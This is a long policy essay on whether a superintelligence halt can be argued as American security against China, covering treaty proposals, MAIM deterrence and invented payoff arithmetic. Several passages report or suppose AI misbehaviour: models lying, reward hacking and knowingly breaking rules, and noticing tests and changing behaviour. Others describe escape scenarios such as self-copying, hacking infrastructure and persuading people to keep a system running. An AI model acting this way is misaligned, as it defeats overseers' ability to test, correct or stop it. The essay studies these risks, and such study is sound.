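# Framing a superintelligence halt as American security rather than cooperation with China

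## The proposed halt, the China objection and the idea of a frame

A superintelligence halt is an enforced stop to the development of AI systems that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several versions, and most require China to stop along with the United States. People in Washington often hear that condition as a request to trust Beijing. Some advocates have therefore started to argue instead that a halt would protect Americans from systems nobody can control, and that threats, chip controls and inspections could hold China to it without relying on goodwill. Whether this argument is sound is a separate question from whether it persuades anyone with power in America.

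### Superintelligence, loss of control and the halt

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from late 2025 that now has 71,390 signatures, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Neither does a system that only matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, which the field calls artificial general intelligence. According to the statement, many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade.

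Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Current models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts, but the developers can still retrain them or switch them off. The fear is that a system with similar defects could be capable enough to prevent its developers from doing either.

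In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how companies make these systems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence stopped. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions or more of a modern model's internal numbers, and no engineer can adjust them by hand to give the model a particular goal. Developers can test what the model does, but they cannot be certain what it will do in situations unlike its training. If a very capable system ends up with goals its makers did not intend, which is called misalignment, Scher and colleagues think human extinction is a plausible result. The system might cause it to eliminate competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They note that many experts put the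 chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%.

A typical halt would stop the large training runs that produce new, more capable general models. It would also stop research into methods for getting the same capability from less computing power, because a limit on one alone would let progress continue through the other. People could still use existing models, work on self-driving cars and other narrow applications, and do small training runs without permission. The draft by Scher and colleagues distinguishes small runs from large ones by the amount of computation they use, which inspectors would check. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's petition want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.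 They acknowledge the downsides of a halt, including lost benefits from better AI and the loss of the American technological lead.

### The China objection

Objections in Washington start with that last item. In 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarised the case for beating China to superhuman intelligence, calling it a rare belief that Donald Trump and Joe Biden share. On this account, China steals American technology, has the talent, political will and patience to use it, and lacks only the best chips. If China still gained a decisive advantage in AI, the US would, under this view, lose its economic and military dominance. Some who hold this view think Western liberal democracy might collapse too.

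Applied to a halt, the China objection is that if the United States stopped and China did not, America would lose either its power or its safety and gain nothing from its restraint. Chinese laboratories would reach the point where the American ones had stopped, and keep going. If superintelligence proved controllable, the Chinese Communist Party would control it, and the United States would have handed its main rival the most powerful technology in history. If it proved uncontrollable, Americans would suffer the same catastrophe they had stopped to avoid, caused by a system they did not design and could not inspect.

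This is a good argument, and advocates of a halt supply some of the evidence for it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, in the newsletter Transformer, reports a similar, later estimate from the research group Neo Research, which in mid-2026 judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to be roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier. Both figures measure the distance to where American companies are now. They do not forecast when China would have superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further away that is. A delay of half a year would be a weak safety plan, and Scher and colleagues do not propose that the United States pause alone. They want every country to stop, with the United States and China leading.

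So the objection works against a halt that America undertakes alone or one that China can secretly violate, but not against one that binds China too. Defenders of the race reply that no such halt is available, and their opponents again concede much of the point. Scher and colleagues expect that if the two countries merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, each would assume the other was hiding some. The dispute then depends more on what America could detect through intelligence and compel by force than on trust.

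The objection also depends on how likely the winner is to control the superintelligence it builds. Someone confident of American control will think a mutual halt gives up a valuable win, but that win is worth little to someone who expects control to fail.

### The race as a frame

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that gives some considerations more weight than others. It can work without false statements or new facts. For example, a proposed data centre brings electricity bills to mind when it is described as a load on the local grid, and national security when it is described as equipment in a contest with China. Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, suggested to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*, that talk of a race with China might make data centres more palatable to Republicans. But he said politicians had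 already asked voters to accept higher energy prices in exchange for security during the war with Iran, and voters were mostly not persuaded.

The race frame is the view that AI is a contest with China that the United States must win. It is older than ChatGPT. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warned about ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia at a hearing in 2016. At a hearing in January 2026, Blake Moore, a Republican congressman from Utah, complained that people kept saying America had to win the race and wondered what strategies they had.

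Mollenkamp's survey of that season's hearings describes many strategies for the AI race, with little in common. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration invoked the race to argue that private companies must be free of red tape. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declared an "AI arms race" while his committee worked on a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for refineries that process critical minerals. Andy Barr of Kentucky wanted more coal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, agreed that America must lead but argued that the administration was throwing the race away by letting some AI chips go to China. He wanted stricter export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to foreign buyers.

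The frame does not settle chip policy, because people who want America to win disagree about how to do it. Stephan Lang, a former American ambassador for technology policy, told Mollenkamp that one theory is to keep China from developing the technology and the other is to get it to depend on America's. Axios reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the export controls a failure that gave China more reason to build its own industry. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that the competition is real but told Mollenkamp that the narrative is "used to unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits, from overriding state AI laws to faster construction.

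The idea of an AI race is vague partly because people mean different things by winning. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said he would define it as the whole world consolidating around American technology, which is a contest for customers. A country could win that contest without building superintelligence, and much of it would continue under a halt that left existing AI on sale. The China objection concerns a different race, to be first to build a system that outclasses everyone else's. Officials who speak of "the AI race" seldom say which of the two they mean. This gives advocates of a halt some room to argue that America could give up the race to superintelligence and still compete for customers. It would still be hard to persuade people, because every other policy justified by the race is presented as a way to speed America up.

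### New words, new arguments and new requests

Talk of "reframing" a halt can refer to a change in the words, in the argument or in the policy that the advocate requests.

Changing the words leaves the proposal and the reasons for it alone, as when an advocate might say "pacing" instead of "pause". Changing the argument means giving a different reason for the same proposal. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about misalignment, but they point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment, so people who do not share that worry might back it for other reasons. Someone who defends their draft, unchanged, as protection for Americans against a runaway Chinese system has changed only the argument.

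Changing the request means asking for a different policy from a halt, such as tighter controls on chip exports or a threat to sabotage a rival's data centres. These policies are easy to confuse with a halt because the same measure can serve opposite ends. In early 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require certain chips to have security mechanisms that verify their location. Locating chips is also central to the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, but the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was about "winning the AI arms race". It would therefore be a mistake to count a vote for the bill as support for a halt.

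The federal government has itself renamed AI without changing what the term covers. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the new name covers whatever the existing statute counts as AI. The statute includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that humans set, such as a film recommender. Existing laws keep their wording for now, although the president's science adviser must propose a new statutory definition.

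The result is two nearly identical terms with very different meanings. Giella (2026) observes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that technology companies usually write "superintelligence" as one word, by which they mean an intellect beyond human abilities. The administration uses "Super Intelligence", two capitalised words, for all AI. On its website for the policy, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. It also promises that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the rewards. That wording is nearly identical to a line in the 2025 action plan, with "AI" taken out.

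California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "superintelligence" for systems near the real threshold. The double meaning is awkward for people who want a halt. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in early December, and a listener used to the federal term could think he meant every chatbot in the country.

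### Calls for a slowdown from inside the companies

By 2026 some of the people calling for a slowdown worked for the companies competing to build advanced AI. On 4 June Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued in a blog post that everyone would be better off with an "option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, quoted the post and explained that the company thought AI systems might be close to designing and building their own successors with little human input. Anthropic thought this could raise the risk of humans losing control, though it added that "we are not there yet". Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

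In late July employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 a day later. Those who signed included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

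The signatories asked for a means to slow or stop AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it. They did not present it as a way to protect America from China, which their statement does not mention. Their reasoning still has the same structure as the China objection, with companies in place of countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back.

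On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories went further and endorsed a slower pace of development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their endorsement makes it harder to dismiss a slowdown as the idea of people who do not understand the technology or want America to lose. But a slower pace falls short of a prohibition, and an agreement among American companies does not constrain China.

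An American government that wanted a halt would have to bring China into it, by agreement or by pressure, and would need support at home for doing so. The security argument therefore has four audiences. Voters would have to find it believable, Congress would have to write the halt into law, and security officials would have to judge whether the threats and inspections could work. The White House, which has promised to win the race, would have to change its view of what winning means.

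## Loss of control as a danger to America whoever builds the system

The security case for a halt rests on the premises that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence and that an uncontrolled one would harm Americans whichever country built it. If both are true, building superintelligence first would not make America safe. Advocates often shorten this argument to "nobody wins", and by September 2026 the phrase had reached the local press in Maine, in the Bangor Daily News' *Nobody wins the race to superintelligence* (2026).

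Someone can accept this argument without trusting China or caring about anyone except Americans, but only if they think there is a substantial chance that control will fail. Most of the disagreement is about that chance.

### Why an American win might not protect Americans

Doubts about control start with how developers train their systems. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system earns rewards that stand in for what its developers want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn these rewards. Some have knowingly broken rules to earn them, as in the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Rewards also shape what a system does without revealing why, so a model that shares its developers' aims can look the same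 in training as one that behaves well for some other reason. Testing is only a limited help, because the best current models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

All of this evidence is about systems much weaker than a superintelligence. It is good evidence that nobody can currently show a superintelligence would stay under control, but weaker evidence that control would fail.

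If developers lost control of a superintelligence, the harm could cross borders, because the system would not have to stay in the data centre where they trained it. Rendall and colleagues think it could copy itself across the internet, hack into critical systems to gain leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested that it could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. These scenarios assume a system far more capable than people. If a Chinese company lost control of a less capable system, it might switch the system off before much of the damage reached anyone else.

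An American win could still protect Americans if it made loss of control less likely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a "healthy lead", American developers could use part of it for extra alignment work while China was still catching up. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not start a preventive war in the meantime and that Washington would want to use its lead this way. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. The lead may also be too short. If China is only three to six months behind, as the estimates in the previous section suggest, half a year of safety work would use up all of it.

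### Mark Beall's two races

Mark Beall, president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made a version of this argument to the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2025. The hearing was titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Its purpose, according to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), was to examine how America could outpace authoritarian regimes in AI.

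Beall told the members that America was in two races with China. One was for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge. He thought people understood this race because great-power competition was familiar. He described the other race, toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time and our own creation". He cited Nobel laureates' warnings of existential risk and said that the people designing these systems were buying remote bunkers. He warned that a superintelligence could destroy electrical grids, develop incurable viruses or empty every bank account in the world.

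He recommended that America "protect, promote, and prepare". A supporter of the race could also have made the first two recommendations. Protecting meant stopping Chinese military researchers from buying, stealing and downloading American technology. Promoting meant deregulation, faster adoption by soldiers and intelligence officers, and selling American AI to allies before they had to choose China's.

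Only Beall's advice to prepare concerned superintelligence. He recalled that the superpowers had stepped back from nuclear annihilation in the Cuban missile crisis, and said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He thought America might need a treaty and should be open to a narrow dialogue with Beijing about superintelligence. With appropriate verification, he said, "maybe there could be a deal". Under his proposal, America would also tell Beijing that it intended to out-compete China commercially and militarily.

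This was shrewd because a congressman could accept Beall's warning and keep nearly every AI policy he already supported. But both of Beall's races use the same chips, data centres and researchers, and he did not say when the race he wanted to accelerate would become the one he wanted to survive. A halt would have to define that point. Beall stopped short of asking for a halt, saying that a treaty might be necessary.

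Another witness, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, told the committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, and that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" because developers also had to get safety right (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025). Beall thought nobody could win the race to superintelligence. They may have disagreed less than it seems, since Clark was talking about "powerful AI", which he defined as a major advance on current systems. A committee member who wanted to support both safety and the race would still have found Clark's position easier to accept.

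### The Manhattan Trap and Miotti's ban

Two months before the hearing, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) addressed people who already favoured a race. The essay is adapted from a longer paper, *The Manhattan Trap* by Katzke and Futerman (2024).

People who want to race to superintelligence usually believe that it would give its owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument. They reason that a system able to defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it, if that country lost control of it.

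Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would make loss of control more likely as well as more harmful. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities improved extremely quickly, perhaps because AI systems had taken over AI research, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Existing control methods might then stop working, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. Competition would add to the pressure to skip safety work. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is. To see why racing is dangerous, the essay's readers "don't need to be certain" that control would be hard.

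The essay also describes two dangers that don't depend on AI escaping human control, so they may persuade a listener who trusts the engineers. If China expected permanent subordination to America, it might attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If America finished the project and kept control, the small group in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over every other American institution, including the military.

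I think of this as an argument that works well against Aschenbrenner and less well against most of Washington.

The argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. As Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, the dominant view in American politics when they wrote was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which is a different aim from building superintelligence first. An official who expects AI to improve weapons and productivity gradually could agree with every step of it and carry on as before.

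*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) claims outright that there is "no technical solution in sight" for controlling AI vastly smarter than people, and its argument does not depend on the racers' assumptions. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition. Like Scher and colleagues, he traces the problem to how developers train these systems, and he cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens in an AI model. He adds that even if a scientist found a solution, another company or country could rush ahead without it.

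Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building superintelligence. He argues that the United States should ban it at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and seek an international agreement based on "trust but verify". Members could use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. He concedes that there is minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation.

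Some of his evidence could support either side. He quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. That shows how much damage a capable model could do, but not that its operators had lost control of it. Someone who wanted America to race could cite the same episode as a reason to make sure America had the best model.

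### A worked example with invented numbers

How likely loss of control has to be before a halt is the better choice for America depends on what else is at stake. A simple example, using only invented numbers, shows how.

Suppose that a halt by both countries is worth 0 to the United States. An American superintelligence that stays under control is worth +100, a controlled Chinese one −60, and loss of control −1,000 whoever caused it. If both countries race, America wins 70% of the time. Let p be the chance that the winner loses control of what it has built. The expected value of a race to America is then

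(1 − p) × (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60) − 1,000p = 52 − 1,052p.

This falls below zero, the value of a mutual halt, once p exceeds about 4.9%. If only America builds, the expected value is 100 − 1,100p, which falls below zero once p exceeds about 9.1%. If only China builds, it is −60 − 940p.

| Value to the United States | p = 2% | p = 7% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | +31 | −22 | −158 |
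| Only America builds | +78 | +23 | −120 |
| Only China builds | −79 | −126 | −248 |

At 2%, America would rather race than accept a mutual halt, even if China were certain to comply. At 7%, it prefers a mutual halt to a race but would do better still by cheating while China complied, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, America no longer gains by cheating, because the benefits of building superintelligence alone don't justify the risk of its own destruction. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint only if the other is restrained. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

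The 9.1% threshold is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from disaster, or 100 ÷ 1,100. It does not depend on America's chance of winning the race or on the harm from a Chinese victory. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives the same rule. The post partly replies to Hunter Ash, who had written that deterrence would not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". He would be right if doom were only as bad as victory was good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

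The bottom row of the table is less favorable to a halt. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, and p stays the same, America does better by racing at any p below 100%, because halting would leave the risk unchanged and guarantee that the system belonged to China if control held. The loss-of-control argument can therefore remove America's reason to cheat on a halt, but advocates who say it makes no difference who builds superintelligence overlook the cases in which control succeeds.

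Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the American policy research organisation RAND, found the same pattern in a different model. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. Let A be the payoff for finishing first, B the payoff for finishing second, and x a cautious country's chance of beating a fast one. Mutual caution is stable if the shared loss from acceleration is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country expects to gain by speeding up while its rival does not. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always want to accelerate too, because it will bear the shared loss either way. The model assumes that one of the countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence, so it compares fast and slower development and does not cover a halt.

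Katzke and Futerman offer a harsher example. In it, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, that China has a 20% chance of building it if America does not, and that domination by China would be as bad as extinction. These leaders would build, accepting a 10% chance of the worst outcome to avoid a 20% chance. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building below 10%.

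An assurance game also requires China to take the risk seriously. If its payoffs mirrored America's in the invented example, it too would be tempted to cheat at any p below 9.1%. The evidence about Chinese views is mixed. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry American researchers. Yet Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering", Thorbecke (2026) wrote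 in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, and Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into such risks.

### When America would do better to stop alone

The case for racing China if it will not stop assumes that the chance of losing control is the same with two builders as with one. A race would probably raise that chance. Rendall and colleagues expect racing countries to move time and money away from safety research, keep more secrets, and cooperate less on making AI safe.

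Suppose, in the invented example, that p is 20% when only one country builds. If America halts and China carries on, the expected value to America is −248. A race is worse than that if it raises p above about 28.5%, so an increase of about 8.5 percentage points is enough to make a unilateral halt the better choice. If p were only 5% with one builder, a race would have to triple it, to about 15%, for the halt to be better.

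This exception matters because it is the only case in which the China objection fails even though China keeps building. It applies only if Chinese developers become more careful when nobody is chasing them, but they might instead keep the same pace to secure their victory. Also, nobody can measure these risks precisely enough to tell 25% from 30%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find conditions in which a country should pause whatever its rival does. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the petition for a prohibition. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and a winner that paused has none. If two countries are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels they illustrate, their formulas make a mutual pause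 stable when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Under the same assumptions, each country should pause even against a racing rival if catastrophe is about nine times as bad.

A country that "pauses" in this model can still reach superintelligence first, but more slowly and safely. This makes pausing more attractive than a prohibition would be, so the model supports a unilateral halt less than it seems to. Roussel and colleagues also describe a situation they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the country behind sees a chance to overtake it. People who raise the China objection have roughly this situation in mind.

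### Listeners who doubt the risk

Someone who puts p at 1% has no reason to accept a halt in the invented example, and many informed people think the risk is small or too speculative to guide policy. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real danger.

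Surveys of AI researchers do not settle the question. In a 2023 survey, 40% gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. A large share of the field therefore puts the risk above the example's 9.1% threshold, but many other researchers may put it lower, and security professionals may not agree with either group.

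Advocates can reply that the risk does not have to be likely if the loss is large enough. If the value of losing control changes from −1,000 to −10,000, the threshold for building alone falls from 9.1% to about 1%. The arithmetic is correct, but a policymaker may reasonably distrust an argument that can overcome any doubt about the probability by making the disaster bigger. The value of winning can also be raised. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that for some people winning might be as good as doom would be bad, and that a leader who hoped AI would cure ageing might personally gain a lot from speed. If the gain and the loss were equal in size, the threshold would be 50%.

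Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite approach, arguing in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they accept that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Under the invented numbers, the gamble also makes sense at 5%, since building alone is worth +45 to America. But they think that these odds are badly wrong, because nobody is close to being able to direct a superintelligence, and that leaders who understood this would no more break a ban than commit suicide. They still want monitoring, and military force if necessary, in case some leaders do not understand.

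If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the strategic problem is much easier. But sceptics don't need to accept their position to be persuaded. In the example, a listener who puts the chance that control fails at only 10% already has reason to keep a halt that China is also keeping.

### From "any nation" to "hostile hands"

The other weak point is how advocates describe the danger. Beall warned of an existential crisis if any nation built superintelligence in present conditions, "and particularly a hostile nation". He then said such systems could do terrible things "in the wrong hands or without guardrails". A system in the wrong hands is still under somebody's control. If that is the main danger, the natural remedy is to put superintelligence in the right hands first, and most members of a committee on competition with China would assume those hands are American.

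Accounts of the hearing differed. The newsletter Nimitz Tech summarised Beall as warning that superintelligence, "especially in hostile hands", could lead to catastrophe. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, said the danger was that any nation developing superintelligence could lose control of it. Wildeford's version supports a halt, but the newsletter's could just as easily support a larger budget for the race.

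Beall had reasons to mention hostile nations. Misuse by China is a real danger that a mutual halt would also prevent, and the hearing was about China. But emphasizing hostile nations can undermine the argument for a halt, even when the danger is still loss of control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of losing control is 5% if America builds the system and 30% if China does. If America wins 70% of races, the average risk in a race is 12.5%. If the risk were 12.5% whichever country built the system, building alone would be worth −38 to America, and it would have no reason to cheat on a halt. With the risk concentrated in China, building alone is worth +45, so America is again tempted to cheat.

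America also has more to fear from being left behind. Racing is 98 points better for America than letting China build alone when the two countries are equally dangerous, and 271 points better when China is the more dangerous builder. A mutual halt is still better than a race in both cases, but in the second case America has more reason to break it and more to fear if China does. Miotti avoids the problem by saying that no country has an interest in any actor building superintelligence, "including itself". An advocate speaking to Congress could do the same by describing an American company that loses control of its own system.

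## Stopping a rival by threat and denial

A government that expects China to cheat on a halt could try to make the cheating fail. It would have to find a Chinese project in time and stop it, either by damaging it or by limiting its supply of chips. This approach relies less on goodwill than any other version of the security argument, because the government need not persuade Beijing that superintelligence is dangerous or trust any Chinese promise. But the best-known proposal of this kind is not a halt, and it leaves American projects just as exposed to Chinese interference.

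### How MAIM is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, described a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

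Under MAIM, states act to stop a project that could give one state an advantage its rivals could not recover from. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at a pace people cannot match. A government that discovered a rival doing this would fear that the rival might lose control of the result, or keep control and become overwhelmingly powerful. Either outcome would threaten the government's survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to disable the project without waiting to find out which would happen.

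The previous section's case for a mutual halt depended heavily on p, the chance that the builder loses control, but the case for stopping a rival depends on it much less. Under the invented payoffs used there, a rival's superintelligence is worth −60 to a country that is sure the rival will control it, and −1,000 to one that is sure the rival will lose control. Both values are negative, so even a general who dismisses the risk of runaway AI has a reason to stop the other side.

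The threatened responses escalate in steps. The mildest is espionage, which a government uses to learn what its rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Open cyberattacks follow, and then physical strikes on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, a state could threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

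Each side holds back because it expects the other to wreck its project before the project pays off. The threat does not have to be certain to succeed. In the earlier example, if p is 2%, America gains 78 by building superintelligence while China abstains. Suppose that a sabotaged project would cost America 50 in wasted investment and damage, and let s be the chance that China manages to sabotage it. Building is then worth

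78(1 − s) − 50s = 78 − 128s,

which falls below zero once s exceeds about 61%. If p is 7%, the gain from building alone is only 23, and a 32% chance of sabotage is enough to cancel it. A threat can therefore keep a country to a bargain that its own fear of losing control would not.

Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect. A state could bury its data centre, but that would take years longer and cost far more than building on the surface. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

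Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. It can't stop a terrorist group that has no data centre to lose, so they add nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from such groups. Governments would track high-end chips much as they track nuclear material. The third part is competitiveness. America would make more of its own chips, and its armed forces and businesses would adopt AI faster.

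The strategy permits much competition below the threshold. Companies could keep training better models, selling them and supplying them to the military. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". They reject a voluntary moratorium because, they argue, armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They do not rule out superintelligence permanently, and suggest that in calmer times countries might run a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision and share the benefits.

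The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would intervene much earlier, long before AI systems were doing AI research by themselves. Someone who wants such a halt can use the reasoning behind MAIM, but adopting MAIM would not commit a government to one.

### Where the deterrent could fail

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state cannot deter a project it does not know about. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. A government could miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies to find out what satellites cannot show. That is reasonable for a project with hundreds of staff, some of whom leak information, but less so for a breakthrough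 that a small team makes on chips the company already owns.

Even with good intelligence, the two sides would have to know where the line was. Companies are automating their research gradually, so it is unclear at what point China should decide that "an intelligence recursion" has begun and attack. David Abecassis, who worked with Scher on the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line needs to be clearer and to come earlier, because a state that waited for the recursion to begin might not have time to respond. An earlier line would be easier to defend, but it would also forbid more, which would make MAIM more like a halt.

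Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear in advance. This would reduce misunderstandings about the response, but it would help less with the more likely dispute, over whether a particular American laboratory had crossed the line.

The other danger is that an attack on a data centre starts a war. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count MAIM as racing, since mutual deterrence slows both countries down, and they accept that it would avoid the harms of a race. But they object that it relies on threatening military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack, and they think that would be dangerously unstable.

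Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They propose building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and they expect the lower rungs of the escalation ladder to be enough. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the regime by comparing it with the alternatives. The comparison matters because an unrestrained race also risks war, but it does not make the threat of a strike believable, as deterrence requires.

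The invented numbers can show how much risk of war a government might accept. Suppose America is building superintelligence alone, p is 7%, and China's payoffs mirror America's. Doing nothing is then worth −126 to China. Suppose also that a strike would certainly stop the project and that war would be as bad as losing control. China should then strike only if the chance of war is below 12.6%. If the strike had a 50% chance of working, the limit would be about 6.3%. At p = 2%, the two limits fall to about 7.9% and 3.9%.

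The threat is most believable from a government that takes loss of control seriously. A government that doesn't will still dislike its rival's project, but it has less reason to risk a war over it, and the rival knows this. MAIM can work without trust. Its supporters hoped it could also work without a shared fear of losing control, but it works better if both governments have some of that fear.

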